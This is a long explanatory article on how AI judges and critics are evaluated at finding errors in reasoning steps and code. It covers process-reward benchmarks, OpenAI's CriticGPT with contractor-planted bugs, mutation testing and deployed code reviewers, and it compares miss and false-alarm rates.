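| BIG-Bench Mistake, accuracy | Qwen3-30B Instruct: 47 | Qwen3-30B Thinking: 65 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | GPT-4o: 62 | o1-mini: 88 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | Qwen2.5-32B: 49 | QwQ-32B: 72 |
| PRMBench, PRMScore | GPT-4o: 67 | o1-mini: 69 |
| PRMBench, PRMScore | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 66 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 69 |
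| C2-Faith, exact step | DeepSeek-V3.1: 56 | o4-mini: 68 |

The reasoning-trained judge wins every row, but by widely varying margins. GPT-4 and o3 are about two years apart and differ in much more than reasoning training. The two Qwen3-30B models are the same size, so they make a cleaner comparison. Between those two, the gain came from sorting words (3% to 51%), closing brackets (15% to 38%) and logical deduction (57% to 77%). They scored 76.4% and 76.0% on multistep arithmetic, so reasoning training made almost no difference on the task closest to ordinary maths marking. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model that learned from another model's reasoning, did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting.

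On PRMBench, the only large set of planted errors here, the advantage of judges trained to reason shrinks to two or three points. Bad labels limit every judge's score, and the test penalises judges for accepting steps that are merely redundant. Either could plausibly explain the smaller advantage, but neither explanation has been tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also beat GPT-4o by raising fewer false alarms rather than by catching more errors.

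In tests that measured false alarms, the better reasoning-trained judges didn't simply reject more. QwQ-32B's accuracy on ProcessBench differed less between faulty and sound solutions than the ordinary open models' accuracy did. o4-mini had the lowest false-alarm rate in both C2-Faith experiments, though its 40% rate on whole solutions is too high for unsupervised use. BIG-Bench Mistake has too few sound solutions to measure false alarms reliably.

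Reasoning training helps less in some other settings. Mahmud found that a thinking mode made no difference in reviewing hardware code. In *AR-BENCH* (2026), which covers errors in legal judgments, general models were best at detecting and classifying errors, and reasoning-trained models did better only at correcting them.

von Recum and colleagues also planted errors in a model's own unfinished reasoning, such as a false mathematical fact, and let it continue. On 600 maths problems that all nine models could solve, most models still reached the right answer in most attempts, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovering this way is easier than judging, because a solver can abandon a bad line of thought without ever saying which step was wrong.

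### Judges trained for the job

Training a model specifically to check steps hasn't reliably produced a better judge than a strong general model. On ProcessBench, five open process reward models scored between 27 and 42, compared with 62 for GPT-4o. Several of them were trained on automatic labels, which rate a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues point out that such labels are unreliable when models often reach right answers through faulty steps. Their own reward model, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5, compared with 19.9 for the 7B general model they built it from, so the human labels helped.

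The best later reward models come closer to the general ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 on PRMBench, within a point of the leaders. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method that beat the smaller amount of supervision it was compared with. The method also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on one of the four ProcessBench sets, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, was still the strongest overall.

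A reward model can also be good at choosing answers and bad at finding errors. Song and colleagues had seven reward models pick the best of eight answers to maths problems. Their success rates ranged only from 73% to 75%, while their PRMScores ranged from 47 to 66, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Math-Shepherd-7B was the worst of the seven at finding planted errors and the second best at picking answers. The seven differed so little at picking that their ranking on that task is mostly noise, but a developer who tests a reward model only by its picks will learn almost nothing about whether it can find a wrong step.

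Another approach is to use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason, rewarding it when its verdict is right. *JudgeLRM* (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters this way and compared the 7B judge with a version of the same model trained to imitate example judgements. The reinforcement-trained judge's gain in F1 was larger in subjects where a greater share of questions need reasoning. The fitted line is *gain* = 0.2 × *share* − 1.05, which gives no gain when the share is about 5% and a gain of about 9 points when it is 50%. The test used ordinary comparisons of answers, without planted errors, so it does not show whether reasoning helps a small judge find a particular wrong step.

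*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also compared small judges with their thinking mode on and off. Rubrics, worked examples and reference answers improved the non-thinking judges, but they still did worse than the thinking ones. On a multilingual test of preferences, thinking judges scored 84.5 and non-thinking ones 75.6. Small judges tend to be lenient, though. The three best in *SLMJury* (2026) were Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, and 60% to 65% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The rest were rejecting correct answers, often in competition maths with unusual notation.

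### The newest models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026 on finding a wrong step. The closest result for a recent frontier model concerns proofs, which have no final answer to check. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and a smaller open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged proofs with natural errors. The two models balanced misses against false alarms very differently. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs they missed contained reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, or structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. These are hard to catch one line at a time because each line can look reasonable on its own.

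*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted an error in a lawyer's argument and had eight models write the court's ruling, with the correct record available. The error reached the ruling in only 2.9% of 3,832 cases. But the models named and rejected the error in only 9% of cases under a plain prompt, and in 25% when the prompt spelled out their duty to do so. Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others, at 53% and 84%. A correct ruling doesn't prove that a model checked the record, since it may have memorized the case. A ruling that avoids the error without mentioning it is also little help to anyone who needs to know that the lawyer's argument was wrong.

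## CriticGPT: bugs inserted by hand into code written by ChatGPT

A judge that reviews code has no numbered steps to choose from. It has to say what is wrong as well as where, because a vague complaint doesn't much help the person who must fix the program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write such reviews and tested it on bugs that people had inserted by hand into ChatGPT's code.

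OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to help train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid contractors compare a chatbot's answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings and supplies the rewards. A contractor who overlooks a bug therefore helps teach the chatbot to write it. Two years before CriticGPT, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's description of them.

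CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages of the answer and attaches a comment to each. One task asks for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks that the file's path begins with the text "/safedir", so it would also open a file in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted that line, explained this flaw and suggested a safer function.

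### How contractors planted the bugs

The code came from real ChatGPT conversations. McAleese and colleagues kept responses in which at least half of the lines were Python, and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. In one example, a function should create several separate empty lists, but the edited version creates one list and refers to it several times, so an item added through one reference appears in all of them.

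The contractor also had to test the bug on a model critic, and was instructed to write one that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found it every time, the contractor was supposed to think of a trickier one. The team updated the critic twice during the project, so it was ChatGPT for some of the data and an early CriticGPT for much of the rest.

The one-in-three rule is a weak filter. If a critic finds a bug in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes the rule 88% of the time, and one that it finds nine times in ten still passes 27% of the time. The team also did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that bugs became noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the researchers.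 Most of that effect probably came from contractors seeing their easy bugs fail and inventing subtler ones.

The catch rates are hard to generalize to other code. Contractors chose the bugs partly because a model had trouble with them, so a similar model will look worse on them than on ordinary bugs. Nobody screened the bugs for how hard they were for human reviewers, which puts the models at a disadvantage in comparisons with people. CriticGPT has an advantage, though, because most of its training data consisted of bugs planted in the same way.

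McAleese and colleagues also checked whether the edits left obvious traces. They trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did better. But even a good classifier's predictions did not necessarily indicate whether a critic could find the bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still identified the planted bug about 54% of the time.

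### Scoring a written critique

Contractors graded the critiques. They read a description of the known bug, then saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
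- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

A rating of 4 meant "I'm unsure" on the first four questions. The researchers compared ratings only within each set of four critiques, because people are more consistent when they compare things directly. A critique rated 2 for completeness counts as better than one rated 1, whatever the numbers mean to that rater. The researchers converted the overall ratings to Elo scores with the formula that Wu and Aji used.

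This test is stricter than most in the earlier sections. In the FBI test, a judge could get credit for catching an error even if it lowered its score for an unrelated reason. Here, a critic gets credit only if a person recognises the planted bug in its critique. However, all the code in the two main test sets contains a known bug, so the results include no false-alarm rate for sound code. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems partly make up for this.

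Planting the bugs also made the grading more reliable. Contractors agreed far more often about whether a critique named the known bug than about the other questions. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code, with no bug description to guide them, they often disagreed about which was better. A critic may make an obscure claim about a library the rater has never used, or leave out a serious problem that the rater hasn't noticed either. Someone who has just planted a bug knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

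### Training the critic and searching for the best critique

CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT in the study. For each piece of code, the contractor who had planted the bug ranked three model critiques together with their own description of the bug. Comparison with independent raters showed that contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

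The last stage takes place when the critic is in use. The researchers called it Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the critic to keep quoting passages, which makes it keep looking for problems, and works like this:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, which gives four partial critiques.
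2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program inserts the marker again at the end of both, and the critic writes four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths. The program picks the one with the highest value of *reward-model score* + *λ* × *number of quoted passages*.

The number *λ* sets how much weight the program gives to length. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.4. With *λ* at 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9. With *λ* at 0.3, the long one does, 3.9 to 3.6. A developer can therefore make the critic write more or fewer comments without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT between two and five quoted passages on average. Most of their results use the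 setting that averaged four.

### Better than paid reviewers

The people in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. CriticGPT had only the text of the question and the answer.

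CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues looked into why people did so badly. Without help, reviewers made fewer comments and often didn't know a particular library, and some of the bugs were very hard to see. The researchers thought it "surely possible" to find people who would beat the models, but these reviewers were the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, so they were the right baseline for OpenAI's purpose.

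Specialised training accounted for much of CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching CriticGPT through scale alone would take roughly 30 times the compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is a strong argument for specialised training, but the estimate is rough because it extends a trend beyond the models that existed. It would probably also be smaller for natural bugs, where reinforcement learning gave CriticGPT less of an advantage over ChatGPT.

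Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics trained on code with planted bugs. However, GPT-4 did the grading in that experiment, because the researchers didn't think the weak critics were worth the cost of human raters.

### Inserted bugs and natural ones

The second test set contains natural errors, called "detected" bugs. The researchers took these from answers that a contractor had rated low during ordinary ChatGPT training while pointing out a clear problem. Detected bugs were less severe than inserted ones and easier for people to find, which isn't surprising, since a person had already found each one.

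The table shows how often contractors preferred one critique to another on this set. Ties count as half.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT's help against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the more usual 95% one, so these results are less precise than they look. Still, CriticGPT's win rate is clearly above 50% in both of its comparisons. The models' win rate against people falls from more than 80% on inserted bugs to 63% on natural ones, which reduces their Elo lead from over 240 points to about 90. CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT is also about 90 points, which implies that contractors liked ChatGPT's critiques of natural bugs about as much as those written by people, although ChatGPT was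 well ahead of people on inserted bugs.

Without the search, training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. This may be partly because OpenAI had used more compute to fine-tune ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims.

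### Catching bugs and inventing them

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include something false. Models that invented more problems were also better at catching real ones. In its review of the "/safedir" function, CriticGPT found the real security hole, but it also complained in alarming terms that the function opened the file only for reading, although the task asked for nothing more.

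People invented far fewer problems than either model. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues admit that the rate was still quite high. The search lets a developer trade caution against thoroughness, but the researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a chatbot for every setting, which was too expensive.

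CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks when a contractor could edit them. Contractors often deleted comments or left them as they were, and less often reworded them or added new ones. The resulting critiques were also much more complete than those people wrote alone. At a given rate of false claims, the teams of contractor and model found more problems than the model alone did at any setting. But their critiques were not more complete than CriticGPT's own, and contractors didn't clearly prefer them.

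OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), put this more boldly, saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is the preference rate in the table, not the increase in bugs caught or the share of cases in which people with help caught a bug.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

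The 6% covers answers in general, but the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem, so the two figures don't show that critiques make people four times as good at finding flaws. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of all the answers, then 24% of that quarter is 6% of the total, and the reviewers would have found as many flaws as the second contractors did without help. They would still have saved a lot of work, because they would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers. A critique can also lead a reviewer to see a problem that isn't there. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor saw no problem that changed the rating by much.

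Even so, the result shows that a critic trained mostly on planted Python bugs could find real flaws in ordinary text. It also shows that human labels are unreliable as an answer key, since some answers that people called flawless had flaws.

### What the experiment left open

The code was short, with answers in the training data averaging fewer than 400 tokens, and the critic never had to deal with several files. Each bug could be explained by pointing at one place, while real bugs can be spread over many lines. McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that inserted bugs are quite different from the mistakes models make, and suggest training a model to insert the bugs.

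The researchers' biggest untested assumption is that the chatbot will learn to write better code if contractors catch more bugs. If the critic consistently misses certain kinds of bugs or repeats the same false claims, it could pass those errors on to the contractors and then to the chatbot.

In one experiment, described in the appendix, critiques made no significant difference to whether people reached the right verdict. The researchers took hard programming-competition problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, with a critique of each but no way to run the code. An early critic wrote the critiques, without the search. It had only one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, so more compute for the critic might have changed the result. But these were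 natural errors in difficult code, where help would be most useful, and the critic's success on planted bugs did not carry over to them.

### Reviewers in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a different code reviewer, built into its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that the earlier research shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT.

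When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The new reviewer can also read the whole codebase and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. This is better than CriticGPT's search, which can only reduce missed problems by raising more false alarms, or the reverse.

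Trębacz and colleagues also have a clearer answer to the question of balance. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the bug would have wasted an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the bug would have wasted ten hours, a 5% chance is enough. A style comment that would save 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. For reviewers that developers use, they therefore put precision ahead of recall (the share of bugs caught). For a judge that supplies rewards in training, they recommend putting recall first and accepting an over-sensitive judge. CriticGPT fell somewhere between these uses, since its readers were people but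 their ratings went into training.

Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% on changes written by people. These numbers measure usefulness in real work, which no planted-bug test does, but they aren't precision rates, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. Even experienced engineers find it hard to tell which comments are right. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the written account, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on her own code and finding after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. She also warns that developers may start to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe, and that the same model reviews the code and writes much of it.

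Outside OpenAI, the trade-off looks at least as severe. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a new review system with two commercial coding agents on a set of code changes with known problems.

| Reviewer | Known problems found | Comments that match a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |
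| OpenCodeReview | 12–20% | 25–38% |

OpenCodeReview's developers ran this comparison themselves. A comment about a real problem that isn't on the list counts as wrong, so the true precision is probably higher for every system. But someone using the first system would read about 13 comments for each one that matches a known problem, and the system would still miss more than 70% of the known problems.

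Running a reviewer several times raises both recall and the false-positive rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) counts a piece of code as flagged if any of several readings flags it, and reports the false-positive rate next to the recall. If one reading catches 40% of bugs and flags 10% of sound code, five independent readings would catch 92% and flag 41%. Readings by the same model overlap in what they flag, so both numbers would be lower in practice.

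*CIVER* (2026) instead uses a trained model to check a reviewer's comments before anyone reads them. This cut false positives from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request (a proposed set of changes to a codebase), a useful reduction, but more than three quarters of them remain.

### Critics that learn from tests instead of people

Contractors spent months planting bugs and ranking critiques to train CriticGPT. Most newer work on trained critics uses programs that run the code. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a judge reads the record of a coding agent's work and says whether the agent succeeded. It gets a reward of +1 if its verdict agrees with the unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should), and −1 if not. This is cheaper than paying contractors, but the reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasons, so a judge can earn it by rejecting a bad program for the wrong reason. CriticGPT's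 raters would have marked down such a critique.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains a model on programs with automatically planted bugs. It rewards a bug report only if the model proves the bug by supplying an input on which the faulty program gives a different result from the correct one. The model gets a reward of 0.3 for calling a program correct, even if it has a bug, and nothing for a false bug report. If a proven bug earns 1, the model should report one only when it has more than a 30% chance of proving it. This directly discourages the model from inventing bugs, at least in small functions where a program can check the proof.

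A test can also replace the written critique. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write a test for a reported problem. A developer can run the test instead of having to reason about whether a comment is right. Because the test itself may be wrong, the model is rewarded for tests that pass repairs known to be correct and fail repairs known to be incorrect.

Some of this work also tests whether a critic leads to better code, which CriticGPT's developers lacked the resources to do. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic alongside a model that writes code, and bases the critic's reward on what happens when the code runs. On 250 programming problems, it lowered the failure rate for all seven types of bug. The largest relative improvements were for errors with imports and external functions (34%) and for crashes and type or numerical errors (28% each). Its written critiques also identified these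 errors most reliably. Its developers point out that the method needs a runnable test for every training task, so it can't be used for work such as writing documentation without a substitute for those tests.

In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small trained critic advised six coding agents as they worked on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agents solved 3% to 22% of the problems on their own, and 5.6 to 16 percentage points more with the critic's advice. These agents are weak by current standards, and a small critic may help stronger ones less.

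*Critique-Coder* (2025) trains one model both to write code and to judge it. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, which is 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on judging gave worse results than training only on writing code. Practice at judging seems to help a model write better code, but much less than CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT in finding bugs might suggest.

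## Mutated functions: judges of ordinary software code

Inserting bugs by hand, as the contractors in the CriticGPT study did, takes many hours of skilled work. A software tool can plant a bug almost instantly by changing one symbol in a program. Software engineers call the changed program a mutant. Timothy Budd built the first tool for making mutants in 1980, according to *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018).

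Engineers normally use mutants to check their tests. They make a mutant by taking a function that passes every test and changing something small, such as a plus to a minus. Then they run the tests again. If a test now fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The more mutants survive, the weaker the tests are. To check a model judge, the tester shows it the mutant and sees whether it rejects the code.

### A flipped comparison

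This Python function returns the largest number in a list.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Changing `n > best` to `n < best` in the function `largest` makes it return the smallest number in a list instead of the largest. The test `largest([3, 7, 5]) == 7` kills this mutant, meaning that the test fails, because the mutant returns 3. The failed test proves that the change matters, so nobody has to decide whether the error deserves a penalty, which graduate students had to do for FBI.

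A surviving mutant proves much less, because the test may be too weak to expose the change. For example, `largest([4]) == 4` passes for both the original and the mutant. If the change is from `>` to `>=`, no test on whole numbers can separate the two versions, because the only difference is that the mutant also replaces the best number with an equal one. This is called an equivalent mutant. *LittleDarwin* (2017) explains that no program can find all equivalent mutants because the general problem is undecidable.

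Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites studies that put them at 10% to 23% of all mutants, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes their share as typically negligible. They matter when testing a judge because correctly accepting one is scored as a miss. If 15% of the mutants were equivalent, a perfect judge would appear to miss 15% of the bugs.

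A tester can avoid this by keeping only mutants that fail a test, but then which bugs count depends on the quality of the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), language models write bugs meant to pass a problem's basic tests, and a much larger set of tests then checks whether each bug is real. A tester with only the basic tests would discard the bugs that pass them, which are probably among the hardest for a judge to notice.

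### 332 functions in three versions

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) first tested judges on natural errors. Eight models wrote functions for CoderEval, a collection of programming problems with tests, and then judged each other's functions and the human-written reference solutions. The judges saw the code and a description of the task, but no reference solution for comparison.

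The researchers first removed 59 of the 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests, and 27 others because an empty or dummy function passed them. That left 374 problems.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but with the same prompt it was too lenient on Java and too strict on Python. It accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the sound ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the sound ones.

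Crupi and colleagues then asked whether the judges had understood the correct functions they accepted or had accepted them by chance. They took 332 correct functions (236 in Java and 96 in Python) that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made two new versions of each. One was a mutant picked at random from a mutation tool's output. The other was a rewrite that behaves the same as the original, made for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent lines, renaming a variable or adding a line that does nothing.

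Each triplet consists of the original function, a mutant with a planted bug, and a correct rewrite. A judge should reject the mutant and accept the rewrite. If it rejects both, it is probably reacting to unfamiliar code rather than to the bug, and if it accepts both, it has probably missed the bug. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Judge | Language | Mutants rejected | Rewrites accepted |
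|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | 88 or more | 79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 97 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java | 88 or more | 54 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python | 88 or more | 46 |

Both judges did well on the mutants, but neither was reliable on the rewrites. In Python, GPT-4-turbo judged both versions correctly for between 61% and 64% of the functions, according to the pair accuracy formula in the first section. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more than half of the Python rewrites, so much of its high catch rate comes from strictness.

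Some of the rewrites may have been rejected by chance. Crupi and colleagues chose 332 functions whose originals both judges had accepted, and a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run would reject some of those originals if asked again. The researchers didn't do this, so we can't tell how many verdicts changed because of the rewrite. They also don't report running the tests on the mutants, so a few mutants may be equivalent to the originals.

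*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design to study a different question. It plants a fault in a program, then adds misleading comments, misleading variable names or unused code and tests whether a model can still find the fault.

### Why the judges accepted wrong code

Surprisingly, GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the Java mutants but only half of the naturally faulty Java functions. The triplets contain only functions that two models had already judged correctly, so they are probably easier than average. Also, a mutant is an otherwise correct function with one broken part, while a naturally faulty function may omit something the task requires. Mahmud's hardware benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it includes mutants and natural errors on the same designs.

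For each of the eight judges, the researchers read 15 cases in which it had accepted a function with a natural error rather than a mutation. In 37% of the cases, the judge had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly required. In 32%, the judge didn't know that the function needed a particular object or helper from the surrounding code. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, so the judge was largely not at fault.

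The researchers also read 15 cases per judge in which the judge had rejected a sound function. The most common cause was hallucination (33%), where the judge criticised a statement that wasn't in the code or reported something as missing when it was there. Misreading a statement accounted for another 19%.

Crupi and colleagues also conclude that judges underrate code written by people. But the human-written functions all pass their tests, so underrating is the only error a judge can make on them. In a fairer comparison, limited to sound Java functions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the human-written ones and 72% overall. This still suggests a bias, but some of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the problems, since models tend to solve the easier ones.

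### Hints from a program that checks code

Ordinary software that checks for known patterns of error can also help a judge. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (*Beyond Blind Spots*, 2025) tried this at IBM on COBOL, an old language that many business systems still use. IBM's own judges kept missing certain mistakes, such as using a file before opening it or not checking whether a call had succeeded. Many of these were omissions, which were also hard for the judges in the FBI and reasoning tests.

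Experts sorted the misses into six categories, and the researchers wrote a checker that searches code for more than 30 kinds of issue. The checker adds a short message about each issue it finds to the judge's prompt. For the test, a language model wrote 100 new programs with several planted errors in each, and experts confirmed the errors. The test included no matched pairs and no correct programs, so it can't measure false alarms.

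| Reviewer | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, four models | 45–63% |
| Checker alone | Not published, but at least 37–55% |
| Judge with the checker's hints | 48–74% |

For each judge, Fandina and colleagues used as the total every issue that either the checker or the judge working alone had found, rather than the list of planted errors. This sets a minimum for the checker's share, because the checker must have found every issue the judge missed. Suppose the judge finds 11 issues and the checker finds 13, and 4 are the same. The total is 20, so the judge's share is 55% and the checker's is 65%.

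This also means that combining the two lists would score 100%, better than any judge with hints. The hinted judge may still be useful because it explains the issues better than the checker does. The percentages are not shares of all the errors in the code, because they leave out errors that both reviewers missed and count false complaints by either one as errors found.

With the best prompt, judges given hints repeated only 45% to 70% of the issues they had found without them. The researchers conclude that the hints drew the judges' attention away from other problems. But a judge might list different issues on a second run even without hints, and the researchers don't report how much two such runs differ.

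### Judges that approve bad advice

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of comments on code, using 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models corrected each program and wrote comments to help the student, then judged all the comments. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, which contained no planted errors, and found about 7.5% invalid, mostly because the suggestion was wrong and sometimes because the comment described code that wasn't in the student's program.

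Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all fourteen judges.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts every comment is right more than 92% of the time.

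Voting helped a little. A majority vote of the fourteen judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes against a comment were enough to reject it, the judges rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues got better estimates of how often each model's comments were valid by using a statistical correction based on the same relation that Shen and colleagues give. With human labels for five of the models, the largest error in the estimate for the sixth was 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

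### Judges that reject good code

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, found that judges often reject correct code. They showed three judges a task description and a correct function, and asked whether the function met the description. With a prompt that asked only for yes or no, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct functions in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It accepted 22.0% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 11.0% when it had to explain its verdict and fix any fault.

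None of the code in this experiment contained errors, planted or natural, so a judge that always said yes would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose to 85.4% when the prompt told it to describe what the code should do, then what it does, and then compare the two. But without faulty code, we can't tell whether the judge became more accurate or only more lenient.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) filled this gap by pairing each correct function with a faulty version. Most of the faulty versions came from existing collections of planted bugs. The table shows the HumanEval results as percentages.

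| Judge | Prompt | Faulty functions accepted | Sound functions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 2.4 | 26.2 |
| | Verdict and explanation | 0 | 58.5 |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 2.4 | 26.2 |
| | Verdict and explanation | 1.2 | 34.1 |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 8.5 | 25.6 |
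| | Verdict and explanation | 7.3 | 23.2 |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 5.5 | 34.1 |

The longer prompts made GPT-4o much stricter but had a smaller effect on the other two. On MBPP, a larger set of simple problems, the longest prompt cut the number of faulty functions GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of sound functions it rejected from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught.

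The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the results. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval functions in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 one. In the 2026 paper, Claude's false-alarm rate with the longest prompt is 36.0% in one table and 46.0% in another.

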